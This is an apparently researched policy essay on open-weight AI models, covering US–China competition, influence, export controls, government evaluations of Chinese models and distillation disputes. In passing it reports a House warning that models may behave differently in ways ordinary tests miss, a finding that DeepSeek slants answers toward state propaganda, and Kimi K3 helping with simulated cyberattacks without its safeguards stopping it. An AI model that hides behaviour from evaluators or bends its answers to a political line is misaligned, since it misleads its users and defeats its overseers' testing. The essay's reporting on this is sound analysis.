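OpenAI risked few sales with gpt-oss because the model was weaker than its best closed ones. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) says that open weights suit governments and institutions whose data can't leave the country, customers the company would struggle to serve through an API. OpenAI also hopes that outside developers will improve the models for everyone.

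OpenAI's public and private positions may differ. It signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, but *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, in The Decoder, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic have privately lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models. Both companies face price competition from those models. Many of the letter's other signatories also have a commercial interest, since they sell computing power or want to weaken OpenAI and Anthropic.

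These cases support the theory about chips and cloud computing better than the theory about lock-in. Oversea-Chinese Banking, a large bank in Singapore, uses Google's Gemma to summarise documents, Qwen to help write code and DeepSeek to analyse market trends. It monitors new releases and can switch when a better model appears. Android is harder to leave because people's apps and purchases are tied to it.

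### The argument for American open models

The ATOM Project, the campaign for American open models that Lambert started, wants the United States to invest much more in them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 takes a similar view. It says that open models could become global standards in parts of business and research, and calls for "leading open models founded on American values". The argument goes like this:

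1. Companies and governments build on models that they can download and change.
2. The country that supplies those models gains influence over the people who build on them.
3. If American developers do not publish strong models, people will build on Chinese ones.
4. The influence is worth more than what the United States gives up by publishing.

The first premise is true of many developers but not of most AI users. Chinese models processed 73% of the tokens on OpenRouter in a week around the start of December 2026, and American models processed 19%. But the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that American products had 81% of AI app downloads in the third quarter. Someone who chats with an assistant on a phone doesn't need the weights. The argument therefore applies to the companies, researchers and governments that build AI products, who are fewer but affect many others.

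Good evidence also supports the third premise. In December 2025, Meinhardt and her co-authors counted 22 releases by Chinese developers that ranked above gpt-oss-120b, then the best American open-weight model, on an Arena leaderboard. Lambert and Brand suggest that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people tend to choose the best open model. The congressional committees concluded that no American open-weight model offers companies the same combination of price and performance as the Chinese models. Downloads of gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super indicate that American models can still compete in some size classes.

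### Whether downloads bring influence

The second premise is the weakest. Downloads could bring a country influence in several ways, and they do not all work equally well.

One is the threat of cutting off users. The House committees compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap, and which Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace. Network equipment needs spare parts and updates from its maker, but someone who has downloaded a model can keep running it without the developer's help. China could therefore withhold the next version but not the current one.

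Switching to another model takes work, too. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families whose computing and operating costs reached at least $5,000 each. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months. That is real work, but much less than rebuilding a telephone network, and the estimate was for only one model. A country that lost access to new Chinese weights could keep using the old ones for months or years while it looked for a substitute.

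A developer can also influence what a model says. HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report* summarises an earlier finding by Congress that DeepSeek shapes its answers to fit Chinese propaganda, as Chinese law requires. People who build products on the weights can remove such a bias, which they could not do with a hosted model, but they may not notice it or bother to remove it. The newer House report also warns that models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. If so, neither the licence nor the location of the server would protect users. The report's foreword doesn't describe a case in which an American company used a model with a hidden fault.

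OpenAI argues that the country with the most widely adopted models sets standards that others follow, and compares open models with Linux, the free operating system that runs many of the world's servers. The comparison works against OpenAI's conclusion, because a student in Helsinki started Linux, but its success has given Finland hardly any power over the countries that use it. Google has more influence through Android because it controls the services that come with the system. A country that wants influence from open models would probably need to supply something that users keep coming back for, such as chips, cloud computing or regular updates.

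Llama is a useful test of whether a country gains leverage when foreign developers depend on its models. Chinese developers depended on Llama, an American model, in 2023, and two years later their own models were ahead of it. Their early dependence gave Washington no obvious leverage and probably helped them learn. The same need not happen with Airbnb or DoorDash, because companies that only use a model are less likely to outgrow it than companies that develop their own.

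Political pressure can also limit the influence a developer gains from release. Cursor, now owned by SpaceX, built its Composer 2 programming model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told Congress it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Kimi's wide use gave Moonshot no way to keep Cursor as a customer, and pressure from American politicians may have been enough to drive it away.

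### National models built on foreign weights

The influence argument is most plausible for countries without a frontier developer. These countries can rent a closed model from abroad, train a weaker one from scratch, or adapt foreign weights. Adapting weights is cheap, keeps data in the country and lets local developers improve the model in their own language.

Several governments have paid for models of this kind. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives three examples:

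| Model | Country | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | Japan | DeepSeek V3 |
| A model by Abeja | Japan | Alibaba's Qwen |
| Sea-Lion | Singapore | Alibaba's Qwen |

Japan's national AI programme partly or fully funded both Japanese models. Rakuten launched its model in March 2026 as the largest in Japan, and people learned which model it was based on by inspecting its configuration files. A government can therefore end up paying for a model from a rival country's developer without the public knowing.

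Japan remains an American ally, which suggests building on Chinese weights doesn't change a country's foreign policy. A national programme may still come to depend on a steady supply of better base models. If that supply stopped, Rakuten could keep using DeepSeek V3, but its model would fall behind.

The United States and China are both trying to win over such countries. OpenAI offers gpt-oss through its OpenAI for Countries programme, which helps governments build AI infrastructure, and presents the weights as a reason for undecided states to choose American technology. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai and could help spread Chinese models. A government that wants independence from both powers has reason to welcome the competition, since it can adapt models from each and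 switch between them later.

### Release and American export controls

Critics of release argue that it undermines American export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to keep Chinese developers from training the best models. If an American company spends a billion dollars on computing to train a model and then publishes the weights, a Chinese company can use the model without having the chips to train it.

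This worries people because anyone in China could download a model trained with more compute than any Chinese developer is known to have used. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. More than two years later, the largest known training runs behind Chinese models had used about half as much, roughly 2 × 10²⁵, according to Epoch AI estimates through October 2026 in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

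Yet the best Chinese models are now far better than Llama 3.1. Their developers made up for a shortage of chips with more efficient methods, including designs that use only a small part of the model for each token. Llama helped them early on, but it can't explain how they surpassed it. The evidence fits a modest version of the objection, that open American models saved Chinese companies time when they knew less.

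Supporters of release reply that China already leads in open weights, so an American model no better than Kimi K3 would give Chinese developers little that they lack. This argument is a good defence of releases such as gpt-oss, but not of releasing a model at the closed frontier. In June 2026, the best open-weight model was nine points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. Publishing an American model one point ahead of the best open one would have won users with little strategic harm, but publishing Fable 5 would have given every developer in China a model nine points better.

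Whether the fourth premise of the case for American open models holds therefore depends on which model is released. The United States gives up least by publishing models that roughly match the best Chinese ones and keeping its most capable models closed. That policy would require steady spending, since each new Chinese release raises the level that American open models have to reach.

Export controls work better on chips than on published files. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points. On 16 November 2026, the Trump administration issued rules to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip restrictions by using American chips remotely in other countries' data centres. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access*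 (2026) describes the aim as limiting China's ability to train its best models.

### American evaluations of Chinese models

Whether release would help China depends on how good Chinese models already are, so the US government tests them. Open weights make this easy, because a government can download a rival's model and run it without the developer's cooperation. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) describes this as an unusual chance for the two countries to check each other's compliance with shared rules.

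CAISI, the US government's testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek had rated it roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, especially in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software. It nearly matched the best models in mathematics. It was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of comparable ability, in five of seven tests.

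CAISI, a US government agency, estimated that a Chinese model was eight months behind American models and concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the gap is fairly steady on the Artificial Analysis index and suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. That possibility is a fair reason to look for other evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has less of a stake in the rivalry, estimated that the same model was five to seven months or more behind on cyber tasks, so CAISI's estimate is high but not implausible. CAISI's claim that the gap is widening is much less certain.

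The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
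| ExploitBench, full control of the target | 0 of 41 tasks | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Simulated network attack, average step reached | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with any of this. The testers switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The table is therefore a good comparison of what the two countries' developers can build, but it overstates the help an ordinary customer would get from the American models.

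Kimi K3's low price per token may not make a task cheaper, because it uses far more tokens than its American competitors, according to Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI*. The 90% saving that Revolut reports suggests that the difference can still be large, although it may not apply to harder work.

### The disputes over distillation

Distillation complicates the argument about export controls, because it works on closed models too. The House committees say that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. They conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on it. Congress had earlier judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek used the technique. Beijing denies the accusations, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government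 systems*

Three claims tend to run together in this dispute:

- A company broke a provider's rules to get the answers.
- It trained a model on them.
- The model's abilities come mainly from that training.

Fraudulent accounts are good evidence for the first and make the second likely, but they are little evidence for the third. To establish the third, someone would have to compare the model with one trained the same way without the American answers, and only the developer could easily do that.

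The White House claims that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Semafor reports that some AI experts are sceptical. Fable 5 came out only weeks before Kimi K3 launched in mid-July 2026, so Moonshot could have used its answers in the last stages of training but is unlikely to have used them in the long pretraining run. It could also have collected answers from older Anthropic models. Kimi K3 trails the leading American models by a large margin on ExploitBench, which suggests that any distillation did not give it their cyber abilities.

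If distillation works well, keeping weights closed protects a company's lead less than it appears to. A closed developer can look for suspicious accounts and shut them down, but that no longer protects it once a competitor has trained a model on its answers and published that model, because other companies can then build on it for free.

The House committees want to punish unauthorised distillation but permit an American version of it. They propose a national open-weight initiative that would give developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. With this help, developers could produce strong open models much faster. But OpenAI and Anthropic would be helping to create free competitors to their own products, so they would presumably want to be paid or to limit what others could learn.

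### Restrictions in the United States

American policy encourages open weights from American developers while discouraging the use of Chinese ones. The main steps in 2026 were:

- June: Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that officials from several agencies approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.
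- July: the White House leaned towards banning specific Chinese models and away from a general ban, according to the New York Times.
- October: the Department of Homeland Security published an order, dating from late July, that makes civilian federal agencies remove DeepSeek's products.
- November: the House committees recommended extending this to all Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

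None of these steps stops an American company from publishing weights. Most private businesses could still use Chinese models even if Congress adopted the committees' proposals.

One reason for the department's DeepSeek order is a concern that data from government employees or contractors could end up in China, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). This concern makes sense for DeepSeek's own app and API, which run on Chinese servers. It makes much less sense for weights on an American server, and the House committees acknowledge that running models in the United States greatly reduces the risk. The order nevertheless covers other companies' products if they use DeepSeek's model or were developed with it.

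A broader ban would be hard to define. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* gives two unclear cases: a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, and a derivative hosted in Europe. A ban would also be expensive for small companies. The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies opposed restrictions in a letter of 22 July, citing a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. The signatories have an obvious interest in cheap models, but a ban would still impose real costs on them that foreign competitors would avoid.

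### Restrictions in China

China's government has mostly encouraged open release. The State Council, its cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". According to an analyst at the research firm Omdia, China also wants alternatives in case the United States cuts off access to American technology. In July 2026, however, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met with leading AI companies to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models.

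On 16 October, the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. ChinaTalk explains that the draft covers the weights, source code and other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its developers used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, use or safety.

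No released Chinese model is known to have reached the first threshold, which is about five times the largest Chinese training run. Four exceed the second, including Kimi K3. The third is so vague that it could cover many more. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm, reports that the draft would separately ban exports of models trained on data that the state classes as "core", and require a licence for many of those trained on "important" data.

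The rules depend on how a foreign user gets the model:

| Form of access | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence after registration |
| Model on the developer's own servers abroad | May get an automatic licence |
| Private transfer of weights to a foreign customer | Needs an export licence |

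The ministry presents the automatic licences as support for open-source AI, according to *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* in the state-run Global Times. The ministry has not said clearly whether a model with a custom licence like Kimi K3's would count as open source. Officials would learn about each release in advance and could later stop granting licences automatically. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing can cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

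ChinaTalk points out that the draft gives developers a reason to publish large models before it becomes law, because the controls exempt weights that are already public. Once it is law, a developer could avoid the second threshold by building a model with slightly fewer than 2 trillion weights. It could also sell API access, which would involve less paperwork than publishing weights and bring in more money.

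China's AI export controls were still only a proposal on 17 November, two days after the public comment period ended. Since 16 October, a temporary rule has required exporters to register exports, including when a Chinese company licenses weights to someone abroad. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, expects uncertainty for Indian companies that use DeepSeek and Qwen. They can keep the weights they have downloaded but don't know whether they will be able to get the next versions.
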